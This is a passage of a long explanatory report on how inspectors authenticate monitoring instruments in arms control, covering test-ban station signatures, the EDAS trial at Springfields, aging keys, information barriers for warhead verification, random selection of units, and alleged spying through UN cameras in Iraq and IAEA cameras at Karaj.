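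Although the wider problem came from test-ban monitoring, Simmons traced this discovery to a 1978 plan for counting missiles. The United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles it had in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. According to ScienceBlogs (2018), a sealed unit in each silo would report "missile" or "no missile", and a Soviet-built module inside it would authenticate the answer. Ten bits hidden in the authenticated answers would be enough to identify any one of the 1,000 silos. Even if each answer carried only a couple of hidden bits, repeated queries might have supplied all ten, and the Soviet Union would have known which silos to target.

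The US National Security Agency accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it easy to prevent in practice. The United States never used the plan, which Simmons attributed to its cost. Some details of his account are doubtful. The ScienceBlogs article reports a failed attempt to work out the original method from it, and one reader of the article suspected that Simmons had the wrong missile. The mathematics of the later schemes is public and doesn't depend on his account.

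A host can defend itself by insisting on a scheme in which each message has exactly one valid signature, so the signer has nothing to choose. If the scheme uses a random number, the host can help choose it. The host can also keep sensitive information away from the signing device. A device in a missile silo could leak a military secret, but one attached to a seismometer receives little except ground vibrations, which the monitor gets anyway.

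### Test-ban stations run by their hosts

In the network that monitors the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, institutions in the host countries run the stations, and their staff set up the signing keys. Some stations monitor the ground, oceans and air for explosions, and others sample the air for radioactive particles and gases.

*Public-key data authentication for treaty verification* (1992) describes a public-key module that Sandia had built for treaty monitoring. A later Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommends using public keys for any treaty with many members and signing data at all critical stations.

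Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) outlines how the network signs and checks its data. A security token at the station generates the key pair, and the operator uploads the public key to a certificate authority through a secure portal. The station attaches a signature to each frame, a short block of data. The International Data Centre in Vienna and the national data centres retrieve the station's certificate and check the signatures. If a signature fails, the centre in Vienna does not use those data to detect events. Commands to the station also need signatures.

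Running the system takes trained people in many countries. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) advertised a three-day course for April 2026 on generating keys, requesting certificates and installing them on several makes of equipment.

The station's equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that detects intrusion, and the station reports the switch's state to Vienna. These measures offer limited protection against the people who have the keys. If they disconnected the seismometer and fed in a recording of quiet ground, the token would sign the recording.

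Analysts also guard against tampering in the network by watching for sudden changes in a station's background noise and comparing its signals with those from other stations. A sizeable underground explosion shakes seismometers in many countries, so if a host tampered with its own station, that station's data would conspicuously disagree with the others. The neutron counter has no comparable instruments to check it against, so the IAEA has to rely heavily on protecting the counter itself.

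Someone must also vouch for the stations' public keys. Crawford and Chadwick, in *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, describe how an international organisation approached this from 1999. They do not name the organisation, but its mix of atmospheric sampling and vibration sensors in the earth and oceans closely resembles the test-ban network. Member countries each insisted on deciding for themselves whether data were genuine. The designers therefore required several people to request the same certificate before the authority could issue it, and let nobody work alone on a critical part of the system.

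The organisation considered splitting the authority's key mathematically among several holders. However, several governments preferred the Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), partly because its keys were meant only for signing. RSA, the main alternative, could also encrypt, and governments then worried about exporting encryption technology. There was not yet a practical way to split a DSA key, so the organisation relied on procedures instead. Some detectors deep underground were too limited to produce a standard certificate request, so observers had to go to the site and vouch for the new key in person.

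These rules make it harder for one corrupt official to introduce a false key, though Crawford and Chadwick acknowledge that the rules do not protect against a malicious minority in every case. The rules also complicated the project, with at least six contractors around the world working on the detailed specifications.

### Copying an operator's instrument

At Rokkasho, inspectors get some of their data by splitting the signal from the operator's sensors. Sandia and Euratom developed a general-purpose device for this job, the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS). They drafted their first agreement in June 2006 and finished the field trial in November 2015.

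Thomas and Hymel (2016), in *AS41*, describe EDAS, a small junction box that fits into the cable between an instrument, such as a weighing scale, and the operator's computer. The operator's signal wires run straight through the box, so the signal still reaches the computer if the box loses power. A circuit copies the signal through a resistor, which protects the operator's line if the box develops a fault. The copy then crosses an isolator, which has no direct electrical connection between its two sides and passes data only towards the inspector. Another isolator separates the power supplies.

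Beyond the isolator, a small commercial computer adds the time and the box's identity to the data, signs and encrypts them, and sends them to the inspector's computer. It also sends regular "heartbeat" messages so that inspectors can tell an idle scale from a box that has stopped working.

*Testing the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*, by Thomas, Baldwin and colleagues, describes what the operator and the inspectors wanted. The operator's main demand was that the EDAS box never disturb the operator's signal, even if the box failed, and that inspectors be unable to send anything back through it. The operator also wanted the right to bypass the box at any time. Inspectors wanted an exact and complete copy of the signal that nobody could alter or eavesdrop on, with enough context to interpret it.

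Sandia tested the prototypes with a simulator that imitated both the instrument and the operator's computer and could send data at 300 to 115,200 bits per second. The testers sent the same data with the box attached and removed, and with it switched on and off, to see whether the operator's signal changed. They also tried to push data from the box onto the operator's line, and they compared the copied data with the original byte by byte. The prototypes passed all the tests, and the team fixed the software bugs it found.

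One remaining weakness was that the box and the instrument time the bits with separate clocks, which drift, so the box could occasionally misread a bit. An error in the last digit of a weight hardly matters, but if a P in a barcode became a Q, the record would refer to a different cylinder. The chip's manufacturer put the probability of a misread at much less than one per cent even under the worst conditions, and months of testing never produced one. Many communication systems have the sender repeat garbled data, but EDAS can't do this because the operator requires that it never send anything on the line, so some risk of error remains.

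The right to bypass the box is a larger concession. An operator can unplug the two cables and join them together, cutting off the inspectors without breaking any rule. The inspectors should notice, since the heartbeats would continue while the data stopped. The design in *Function and Purpose of EDAS in a Safeguards Context* (Thomas, 2016) also detects a disconnected cable. But the inspectors would still have no record of what crossed the scale during the bypass.

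### The trial at Springfields

From March to November 2015, Euratom tested two of the boxes at Springfields, a Westinghouse fuel plant in north-west England. They were at a gate where cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, a compound used in making reactor fuel, enter and leave the plant. One box copied data from a barcode scanner and the other from a scale.

Thomas, Hymel and colleagues report in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)* that the EDAS boxes copied 698 barcode events and 663 weighing events over nine months. All the copied data matched the operator's records. Euratom considered the trial a full success, and the operator was satisfied that the boxes had not interfered with the plant.

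The two streams are more informative together. Suppose a cylinder weighs 2,900 kg when its barcode first appears and 650 kg when the same barcode appears three weeks later. It probably arrived full and left empty, leaving about 2,250 kg of uranium hexafluoride at the plant. Over a longer period, inspectors could estimate how much material the plant processes and which cylinders are inside. The developers recognized that an operator might consider the combined data sensitive even if it did not mind sharing any single weight.

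The trial is good evidence that EDAS copies data accurately in a working plant, but it was not meant to show whether the operator's data were true. The team compared the copies with the operator's records, so a false weight in both would have counted as a match.

The scale sent its readings continuously to a weighing terminal, which passed one on only when the plant's system requested it. Because the box was connected after the terminal, an operator who controlled the terminal could have changed a weight before it reached the box, or never requested it. Sandia generally advises connecting as close to the sensor as possible, but the team and the operator had agreed on this location.

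Moving the EDAS box closer to the scale would prevent cheating at the terminal, but an operator could still put a half-empty cylinder on the scale with a steel weight beside it. EDAS would correctly sign and deliver the misleading reading. To detect this, inspectors would need a camera on the scale or occasional surprise weighings with their own equipment.

The prototypes' resistance to attack was another open question. Before the trial, the developers noted that an inspectorate might want a vulnerability assessment before accepting EDAS. Plans for a commercial version, which Sandia was discussing with vendors in December 2016, included a tamper-indicating enclosure.

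Thomas presents EDAS as an addition to independent instruments, not a replacement for them. It suits old plants and equipment, such as cranes, that inspectors could hardly duplicate. He also suggests using the idea on an inspectorate's own instruments, where a box on the configuration port would record any attempt to change the settings or built-in software.

Finch and colleagues later listed EDAS among the existing systems that might copy crane and transporter data at the fuel-packing plant they studied. No plant had adopted EDAS for this purpose. If one did, the records would need to remain convincing long after the fuel was buried.

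### Keys that grow weaker with age

A key that is secure when technicians install an instrument may no longer be secure when they remove it, because computers get faster and attackers' methods improve. Longer keys take more work to break, so the IAEA chooses key length mainly according to how long the data must stay secret or protected from alteration.

An RSA public key contains the product of two large prime numbers, and anyone who can work out the two primes can compute the private key. The largest number publicly factored from a well-known set of RSA challenges had been 829 bits long since 2020. In September 2026 the record rose to 862 bits and then to 896, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). AI coding agents helped with both. Keys of 1,024 bits, once common, are no longer considered secure.

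Public records of broken keys are also a poor guide to what a government can do in secret. The IAEA's security reviewers already assume that a host has a nation's computing power and expert cryptographers, so they have reason to retire a key well before anyone announces breaking one of the same length.

The concern is with any older device whose keys nobody has been able to update. None of this is evidence that the IAEA's own keys are weak. In its handbook, the agency commits to following the recommendations of standards bodies, including the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ruled out 1,024-bit RSA keys for new signatures after 2013. The factoring records also do not apply to every kind of signature. The test-ban network's 2014 specification used an elliptic-curve version of the Digital Signature Algorithm, which depends on a different mathematical problem.

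If the host broke a signing key while the instrument was still in use, it could forge new readings. Breaking an encryption key would let it read new traffic and any old traffic it had recorded, and changing the key afterwards would not protect the old messages. For many readings this would do little harm, because they need to stay secret mainly until technicians recalibrate the instrument.

Old signatures can become a problem for records of buried fuel, because someone who broke a key in 2050 could use it to sign a false reading dated 2026. The inspectorate would still have the packet it received in 2026, so it need not be fooled. But another government would have only the inspectorate's word that the archive was the original. The inspectorate could guard against this by signing the archive again with a stronger key while the old one was still secure, or by giving several governments a hash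 of the archive each year.

Keys can be replaced in the field. *Data Authentication Demonstration for Radionuclide Stations* (1999) describes a command that made a station change its key pair and return the new public key. However, the inspectorate has to replace a key before the host breaks it. If only the old key authenticates the new one, a host that has broken the old key can substitute a new key of its own.

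The equipment may also lack room for a stronger signature. The organisation that Crawford and Chadwick describe set aside 40 bytes in each frame of data for a signature, but a 2,048-bit RSA signature needs 256 bytes. To switch, the organisation would have to change both the key and the data format at every station, and update all the software that reads the data. At the detectors deep underground, even an ordinary key change might require observers to return to the site.

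## How rival states can test an instrument that one of them built

The inspectorate could see the readings from all the instruments described so far, but it could not see those from a nuclear warhead, because a warhead's radiation shows how much plutonium is inside and how the designers arranged it. Weapon states guard those facts closely, and the NPT forbids them to help other states build nuclear weapons. The host therefore won't let an instrument near a warhead unless it has controlled that instrument, while the inspector won't trust the readings without having examined it. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton professor who works on the problem, says that a host that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light" (Princeton Engineering, 2019).

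### How an information barrier works

An information barrier is a combination of hardware and software that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed yes-or-no result. Russia, the United States and the IAEA designed one for the Trilateral Initiative, which they began in 1996. They wanted a way for the IAEA to verify plutonium and uranium from weapons programmes, including intact components of dismantled warheads.

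Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the main instrument, the AVNG. It tests whether a sealed container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (as in weapons material), and whether the plutonium weighs more than an agreed amount. A measurement goes like this:

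1. The operators measure the background radiation and some known radioactive sources. If the results are wrong, the control computer blocks any further measurement.
2. They load the sealed container into a shielded chamber and close the doors.
3. A gamma-ray detector and a neutron counter measure the container at the same time, so that the machine holds secret data only briefly.
4. A computer calculates the isotope ratio and the mass. It has no hard disk, nobody can rewrite its program, and its memory goes blank without power.
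5. The system compares each result with its threshold and passes only "yes" or "no" through a one-way link.
6. The inspector sees a green or red light for each property.

If anyone opens a door during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cuts the power and the data disappear.

All this protects the host's secrets, but it would also conceal cheating. A host that built the machine could include a hidden switch that turned the lights green on demand, then present a dummy and keep the warhead. An inspector might notice odd readings in an ordinary safeguards measurement, but here the inspector sees no readings.

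The AVNG's designers tried to deal with this by giving it an open mode for objects that are not secret. In open mode, a monitor displays the full measurements, and inspectors can check them against what they know about the object. The measuring computer receives no signal indicating which mode the machine is in, so it should behave the same way in both. But inspectors still need to examine the machine to establish that no such signal exists.

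Inspectors also have trouble finding good test objects. They normally check an instrument with samples taken from the stock they are about to measure, which they verify first. They can't do that with secret components, so they have to use unclassified samples that may be quite unlike those components.

US laboratories built two prototypes and demonstrated them in June 1999 and the following summer. Both developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the machine gave no diagnostic information, and the engineers took a long time to find them. Langner and colleagues suggest giving the host a private display of error codes. The display would need its own one-way link, to reassure the inspector that the host was not using it to tamper with the machine.

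### The Russian machine

Under the Trilateral Initiative, the country being inspected would have to supply and certify each instrument, so the IAEA could not use its normal authentication methods (Shea, 2001, *Report on the Trilateral Initiative*). Shea, who ran the agency's office for the initiative, called authentication "the most challenging IAEA task". The lawyers had reached the ninth draft of a model agreement when he wrote, but the initiative ended in 2002 before anyone had signed one.

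Work on the AVNG continued under a contract between US and Russian nuclear laboratories. VNIIEF, a weapons laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, built the machine and demonstrated it to US observers over three days in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report the results for these plutonium samples:

| Sample | Contains plutonium | Ratio below 0.1 | More than 2 kg |
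|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.07 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 kg, ratio 0.25 | Yes | No | No |

The lights showed the correct result every time, including for an "imitator" that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. On the last day the operators disguised one sample as a secret item so that the AVNG would measure it in secure mode. They also opened doors at the wrong moment and cut the power, and the AVNG shut itself down as designed.

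While the operators worked, the US observers sat in a conference room in an open area, connected by telephone. Each afternoon they watched a video of that morning's work. In *AVNG Authentication Features*, Thron, MacArthur and colleagues describe how they checked that the video was genuine. They telephoned to ask the operators to smile and wave at the camera. Each morning they handed over something unpredictable, such as an airline baggage tag, and looked for it in that day's recording. They also chose which sample the operators would measure next.

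They also had some evidence about the samples. Russia had made and certified them, but US analysts had reviewed the acceptance test data, and the containers arrived in Sarov under seals that the operators checked on camera.

The demonstration is good evidence that the AVNG could measure plutonium correctly behind a barrier, but weak evidence that it had no hidden switch, since the Russian side wanted every result to be right and would have had no reason to use one. The observers were better placed to judge the machine than the demonstration alone would have allowed, because they had helped write the specifications and had followed the project for years. Even so, Thron and colleagues say that authenticating such a system will generally not give absolute confidence, and they recommend many layers of partial assurance.

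### What Britain and Norway tried

In 2007 Britain and Norway began designing an information barrier together, the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (Norway and United Kingdom, 2010) reports that each country built a prototype from the same design. The device shows one green or red light and then deletes its data.

Britain and Norway tested the information barrier in June 2009 in a mock weapons laboratory in Norway. The countries swapped roles, so Norway played the nuclear-armed state of Torland and Britain played the inspectors from Luvania. A cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The inspectors used the barrier four times as the hosts took a mock bomb apart, and it gave the expected answer each time.

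The exercise avoided the supply problem, however. Torland supplied all the equipment inside the facility, and its staff took the measurements while the Luvanians watched. Everyone pretended that the parties had already authenticated and certified the equipment.

The seals were a partial exception. Torland supplied them, but the inspectors coated each one with glue containing their own glitter, which set in a random pattern. They photographed the pattern and later compared the pictures in their own office with their own software. Torland could not have swapped a seal without reproducing the glitter, whoever had made the seal underneath. (Some of the seals did peel off the painted walls.)

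Electronics have no equivalent of glitter. The barrier's modular design lets inspectors ask for a replacement for any part before a measurement and take the original away to check. After the measurement, they could examine every module except the one that processes the data, because it might have retained a secret. They would most want to open that module, since it also controls the colour of the light.

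Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports tests with plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, and more in 2014 after the team improved the analysis. The team also wrote the software twice to find out which version would be easier to authenticate. They used Ada, a language that is fairly easy to read but that a compiler has to translate for the chip, and assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to what the chip executes.

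The two governments call the device a research tool and say that using it in a real inspection would be challenging. They also found a problem that would remain even if inspectors fully trusted the electronics. A green light shows that the container holds weapons-grade plutonium, but a plain lump of plutonium could produce it too. Inspectors therefore cannot be sure that the item entering the process is the warhead the host has declared, which the governments call the "initialization problem".

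### Opening some units and using others

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, suggests making several identical copies of the instrument to avoid the dispute over who inspects it last. Their 2012 paper on simultaneous authentication and certification gives the full sequence. The parties design the instrument together, and the host certifies several units. The inspector then chooses one at random to use and one or more to take home, and the parties keep the rest under joint seal as spares. The inspector's engineers can take apart a unit brought home at leisure, because it has never been near a warhead and contains no secrets. Before the inspection, the parties together test the unit chosen for use.

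The supplier doesn't know which units the inspector will open, so altering any of them is a gamble. Suppose it delivers *n* units and has altered *m* of them, and the inspector opens *k*. The chance of opening at least one altered unit is

1 − C(*n*−*m*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible selections that miss every altered unit. With 20 units, 2 altered and 10 opened, C(18, 10) is 43,758 and C(20, 10) is 184,756. About 24 per cent of selections miss both altered units, which leaves a 76 per cent chance of opening at least one.

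Twenty is a realistic number. According to Sandia Lab News, Sandia made fewer than 24 sets of new inspection equipment for New START, a treaty that limited US and Russian nuclear weapons. Russian specialists inspected the equipment for 30 days as part of the approval process.

The supplier also needs an altered unit to end up in service. If the inspector opens ten units and uses only one of the other ten, the chance that it opens neither altered unit and then uses one of them is less than 5 per cent. If all ten remaining units go into service, the chance is 24 per cent, because any altered unit left unopened is then in use.

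These are the chances of opening an altered unit, but the inspector still has to recognise the alteration. The next table again assumes 20 units with 2 altered, and treats each altered unit as a separate chance to spot the change.

| Units opened | Chance of opening an altered unit | Chance of finding the alteration if examiners spot it half the time | Chance if their methods cannot see it |
|---|---|---|---|
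| 5 | 45% | 24% | 0 |
| 10 | 76% | 44% | 0 |
| 15 | 95% | 61% | 0 |

A supplier that was confident nobody could see its alteration would have no reason to alter only two units. If all twenty had the same flaw, the inspector would be certain to open a flawed unit, but would learn nothing more by opening the other nineteen. Random selection therefore protects against tampering with only some units, but protects much less against a flaw in the design they all share.

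Random selection also depends on the units staying identical after the choice. The inspectors take one unit home, while the other stays in a host building that may be many miles from the border. MacArthur and colleagues say that random selection changes the authentication problem without solving it. It gives inspectors more time and better access, but makes it harder to be sure that nobody has touched the equipment since the selection. They recommend building instruments from modules, such as a neutron counter made of six slabs, so that inspectors can take home one slab instead of the whole machine. If the modules are too small, though, inspectors could lose track of them.

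### Looking for changes inside chips

Experiments can partly show how much an examiner can recognise, and for chips the best evidence comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Kison and colleagues, 2023). One team made small changes to the layouts of four chips to stand in for malicious changes. The other photographed the manufactured chips with a scanning electron microscope and used software to look for differences between the pictures and the layouts. The examiner has to open a chip and expose its circuits, so the method suits the units that inspectors take home rather than the ones they use.

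The four chips came from different manufacturing generations, which the industry labels in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and denser chips.

| Chip generation | Changes found |
|---|---|
| 90 nm | All |
| 65 nm | All |
| 40 nm | All |
| 28 nm | Some missed |

On the 28-nanometre chip, a speck of dirt could obscure a whole row of standard cells, the small blocks that carry out a chip's logic. Electronics For You reports 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000. The rate is low, but an inspectorate would have to decide whether each of the 500 was dirt or sabotage before it accused anyone. Innovations Report's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* quotes one of the researchers, Steffen Becker, as expecting better results from a clean room and specialised microscopes. He also thought machine learning could probably find the changes the team had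 missed.

These results are encouraging for anyone worried about a factory or a shipper. They are less relevant to a suspect designer, because the study assumed that the original layout contained no hidden functions. If the supplier's own engineers had drawn one into the layout, the chip would still match it. The chips were also older and much less dense than leading AI chips.

### Old processors and open designs

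If examiners can't understand a modern chip, the parties could use one simple enough for them to understand. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, used an Apple IIe to build an information barrier. The Apple IIe is a home computer whose 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit, and built a working copy from individual transistors.

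Its age matters as much as its simplicity. To compromise it, a designer in the 1970s would have had to plant a flaw that was useful against an instrument nobody had yet imagined and that would escape notice for more than forty years. Kütt and Glaser reasonably consider this implausible.

Their prototype compares an object with a stored "template", the radiation pattern of a reference warhead. This could help with the initialization problem, because inspectors might pick the reference warhead themselves from a deployed missile. The machine counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy bands, and calculates

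χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² / *T*

where *M* is the measured count in each band and *T* is the template's count. If the template has 400 counts in a band and the object gives 440, that band adds 1,600 ÷ 400, or 4. The machine accepts the object if the total over all the bands is low enough.

Kütt and Glaser made 150 measurements of a cobalt source that matched the template and 150 of the same source with a little caesium nearby. The χ² values for the two sets were clearly distinct. At the count rates they expect in an inspection, a measurement would take two or three minutes. The whole program is about 4,000 bytes long, short enough for a person to read.

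The prototype has not measured a warhead, and the template would be a secret that somebody had to store. Inspectors would have to trust not only the processor but also the new circuit cards that supply the detector's high voltage and turn its pulses into numbers. A company still manufactures the 6502, so inspectors would need proof that a particular chip was old or matched the original circuit. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-ray microscopy for this.

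They published the designs of their cards, and the UK–Norway team published its circuit diagrams and software. An open design lets many more people look for flaws, including experts from countries that neither side controls. Joint construction adds people who saw the machine being built. Neither measure shows that the unit in the inspection room matches the published design, so inspectors would still want to open some units, but they would at least know what to look for. Many earlier prototypes were much harder to check, including one that ran on Windows XP.

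### Testing the behaviour of the whole instrument

Inspectors can also look for tampering without opening the equipment. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Fuzz Testing to Detect Tampering in Sensor Systems*, adapt fuzz testing, in which programmers feed a program many varied inputs to find bugs. Testers give a radiation detector a sequence of physical inputs and record its responses while they believe it is sound. Later they repeat the sequence and look for differences. Radioactive decay is random, so the responses never match exactly, and the testers need statistics to tell tampering from chance. In trials with a sodium iodide gamma-ray detector, the method detected two types of tampering.

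Comparing an instrument's recordings with a baseline made earlier could be useful for the unit that stays in the host's building, where random selection is weakest. The comparison checks the detector, electronics and software together, so inspectors don't have to guess which part the host has altered. But the baseline has to come from an instrument without hidden flaws or functions. A flaw the supplier built in at the start would appear in both recordings. The comparison would also miss a hidden function that needs a particular trigger, unless the test happened to supply it.

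### Measuring without recording the secret

Electronics are hard to trust partly because they hold secret data, which gives the host a good reason to keep inspectors away from them. Some physicists have therefore looked for measurements that never record the secret. Such measurements are a physical version of what cryptographers call a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Glaser and colleagues used the phrase "inherent information barrier" in the title of a 2013 paper, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) includes in its reading list on the subject.

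In one such scheme, a neutron beam passes through the warhead to a bank of detectors that store their counts physically, for example as bubbles in a gel. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. Here the agreed total is 1,000:

| Detector | Starting count | Genuine warhead adds | Total | Dummy adds | Total |
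|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,100 |
| B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| C | 550 | 450 | 1,000 | 250 | 800 |

The inspector sees a count of 1,000 on every detector behind a genuine warhead and learns nothing about the warhead, because both sides agreed on that number beforehand. Real counts would vary by about 30 either way, so they would also have to agree on a tolerance.

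A dishonest host could choose starting counts to suit the dummy. To guard against this, the host has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind a trusted reference warhead and which behind the item under test. If the host has tuned one set to the dummy, that set has an even chance of ending up behind the reference warhead and giving the wrong totals. After five rounds with fresh detectors, the host's chance of going undetected is 1 in 32.

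Sandia has worked on another way of comparing objects, called time-encoded imaging. A moving mask makes the detector's count rise and fall in a pattern that depends on the object. With a suitable mask, the patterns from two identical objects can cancel out and leave a steady count. *Warhead Verification Using Time-Encoded Imaging* (Krentz-Wee and Marleau, 2018) presented a prototype called CONFIDANTE.

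With the preloaded detectors, the inspector could examine the equipment after a successful test, since it would contain only the number that everyone already knew. That removes one of the host's main reasons for refusing access. The inspector would still need a reference warhead it believed was genuine, and a neutron source and detectors that worked as the supplier described. If the host's staff placed a genuine warhead slightly out of line, however, the totals would no longer come to 1,000, and the differences would reveal part of the design.

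## Cases in which monitoring or cipher equipment was suspected of spying

Security reviewers imagined most of the attacks described so far, but governments and newspapers have also alleged real ones. In Iraq, US technicians allegedly hid listening equipment in a United Nations camera network. In Iran, officials suggested that saboteurs had used IAEA cameras. Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines, secretly belonged to two intelligence services. The evidence is strongest for Crypto AG, whose owners wrote histories of the operation, and weakest for the cameras in Iran, where the accuser never produced any.

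### The camera network in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. UNSCOM borrowed much of what it needed, including weapons experts from national governments, German transport aircraft and an American U-2 spy plane (Tucker, 1996, *Monitoring and Verification in a Noncooperative Environment*). Before each U-2 flight, UNSCOM told the US government what it wanted to photograph, so the government that supplied the plane knew in advance where the inspectors were looking.

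UNSCOM also had video cameras in dozens of factories that could have made weapons as well as civilian goods. In 1996 US technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to UNSCOM's headquarters in Baghdad. On 2 March 1999 the *Washington Post* reported that the technicians had hidden antennas in this equipment to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, the newspaper described the technicians as intelligence operatives and reported that UNSCOM had neither authorized the operation nor benefited from it.

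The newspaper's opening sentence, as quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy, cited unnamed US government employees and documents describing the classified operation. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said that everything it did was to support UNSCOM. He would not comment on whether UNSCOM had been kept uninformed. UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan, UNSCOM's chairman Richard Butler and his predecessor Rolf Ekeus all denied knowing of such an operation.

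None of these statements contradicts the claim that the antennas existed. FAIR, a media-criticism group, quotes the *Post* as saying that US spokesmen had stopped repeating "any categorical denials". The account is detailed and plausible, but nobody outside the newspaper could question its sources.

It is easy to confuse this operation with another one, which UNSCOM had asked for and the US government confirmed.

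| | Requested interception | Antennas in the camera network |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Coded radio messages of Iraq's security services | Microwave messages between army commanders and their units |
| Purpose | Finding out how Iraq was hiding its weapons | Intelligence unrelated to UNSCOM's task |
| UNSCOM's role | Asked for it | Did not know, according to the *Post* |
| US government's position | Confirmed it | Refused to comment directly |

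Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the messages from the requested interception that were relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. UNSCOM could not check what the United States had left out. Sources in Annan's office told reporters that the intercepted information had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes of December 1998. US officials replied that Iraq was to blame, because the same services guarded both the regime and its illicit weapons. That overlap explains why the interception picked up more than UNSCOM needed, but it does not explain why the United States alone sorted the messages.

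According to a *Washington Post* article of 8 January 1999 that Per Klevnas reposted online, UN inspectors had also secretly installed the equipment for this interception. Iraq therefore had grounds to distrust what inspectors brought into the country, even if the March report was entirely wrong.

### From UNSCOM to UNMOVIC

The Security Council had already set up a panel in January 1999 to consider how monitoring in Iraq could resume. Brazil's ambassador, Celso Amorim, chaired it, and 14 of its 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA. They included Duelfer, according to the UN Security Council's *Report of the First Panel Established Pursuant to the Note* (1999).

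After the spying reports, the Amorim panel still wanted an inspection system that was "if anything, more intrusive". But Springer reports that it also recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of experts on loan, and using monitoring only to carry out Security Council resolutions. The second recommendation would rule out the hidden antennas, and arguably also the supplier's practice of keeping whatever else it overheard.

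In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). The United Nations (2000) published UNMOVIC's organizational plan the following April. Under the plan, most of the staff were UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. UNSCOM's inspectors had received much the same instruction, but Tucker, a former UNSCOM inspector, thought national interests still influenced many of them, "if only unconsciously". The main change was that the UN would now pay the staff. Experts whose governments paid them could work for UNMOVIC only in special circumstances and with its chairman's express approval.

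These rules would make it harder for an intelligence service to place its own technicians beside the cameras, but a loyal UN employee could still install a sealed box from a national laboratory without knowing that it had a second function.

The damage from the spying reports is hard to separate from UNSCOM's other troubles. Iraq had stopped inspections in August 1998 and monitoring in October, months before the reports appeared, and Butler was already under attack in the Security Council. But the reports gave Russia and others another argument for abolishing UNSCOM. Annan, Butler and Ekeus worried that the reports would make future arms-control agreements harder to verify. Inspectors did not return to Iraq until November 2002.

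### The cameras at Karaj

The IAEA had four cameras in a workshop at Karaj, west of Tehran, that made parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Iran removed the cameras after an apparent act of sabotage at the workshop in June 2021, which it blamed on Israel. In a letter of 28 October, Iran told the agency that it was investigating whether "the terrorists" had used the cameras to launch the attack, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access*.

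In November, Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, "categorically" rejected Iran's allegation and offered to let Iran inspect the cameras in the presence of IAEA officials. He later called the allegation "simply absurd". Ynet's *UN watchdog says Iran will allow new cameras at nuclear site* notes that Iran had offered no evidence for it. According to Israel Hayom's *Iran says inspecting new IAEA surveillance cameras for nuclear site* (2021), Grossi argued that the cameras were tamper-proof and could not transmit data remotely once installed.

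The handling of the recordings also counts against the allegation. Under a special arrangement made earlier in 2021, Iran kept the recordings and would hand them over only if the parties restored the 2015 nuclear deal, so IAEA staff in Vienna had no recent pictures of the workshop to leak. Someone could still have leaked older pictures or hidden a transmitter in a camera, and Grossi's word alone could not rule out either.

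Iran and the IAEA settled the dispute on 15 December 2021. The terms, in the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), were short:

1. On 19 December the IAEA would give Iran a sample camera and technical information about it.
2. Iranian security and judicial officials would analyse the camera while IAEA inspectors watched.
3. The IAEA would install replacement cameras at Karaj before the end of the month.

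Behrouz Kamalvandi, a spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization, said in IRNA's *AEOI spokesman* (2021) that nobody could open the IAEA's cameras without its agreement, so Iran needed a sample. He presented the deal as meeting Iran's conditions. But Iran also had other reasons to settle. According to The Iran Primer's *Iran and IAEA Reach Compromise on Karaj*, the United States had warned that the IAEA's Board of Governors would otherwise hold a special meeting to vote on censuring Iran.

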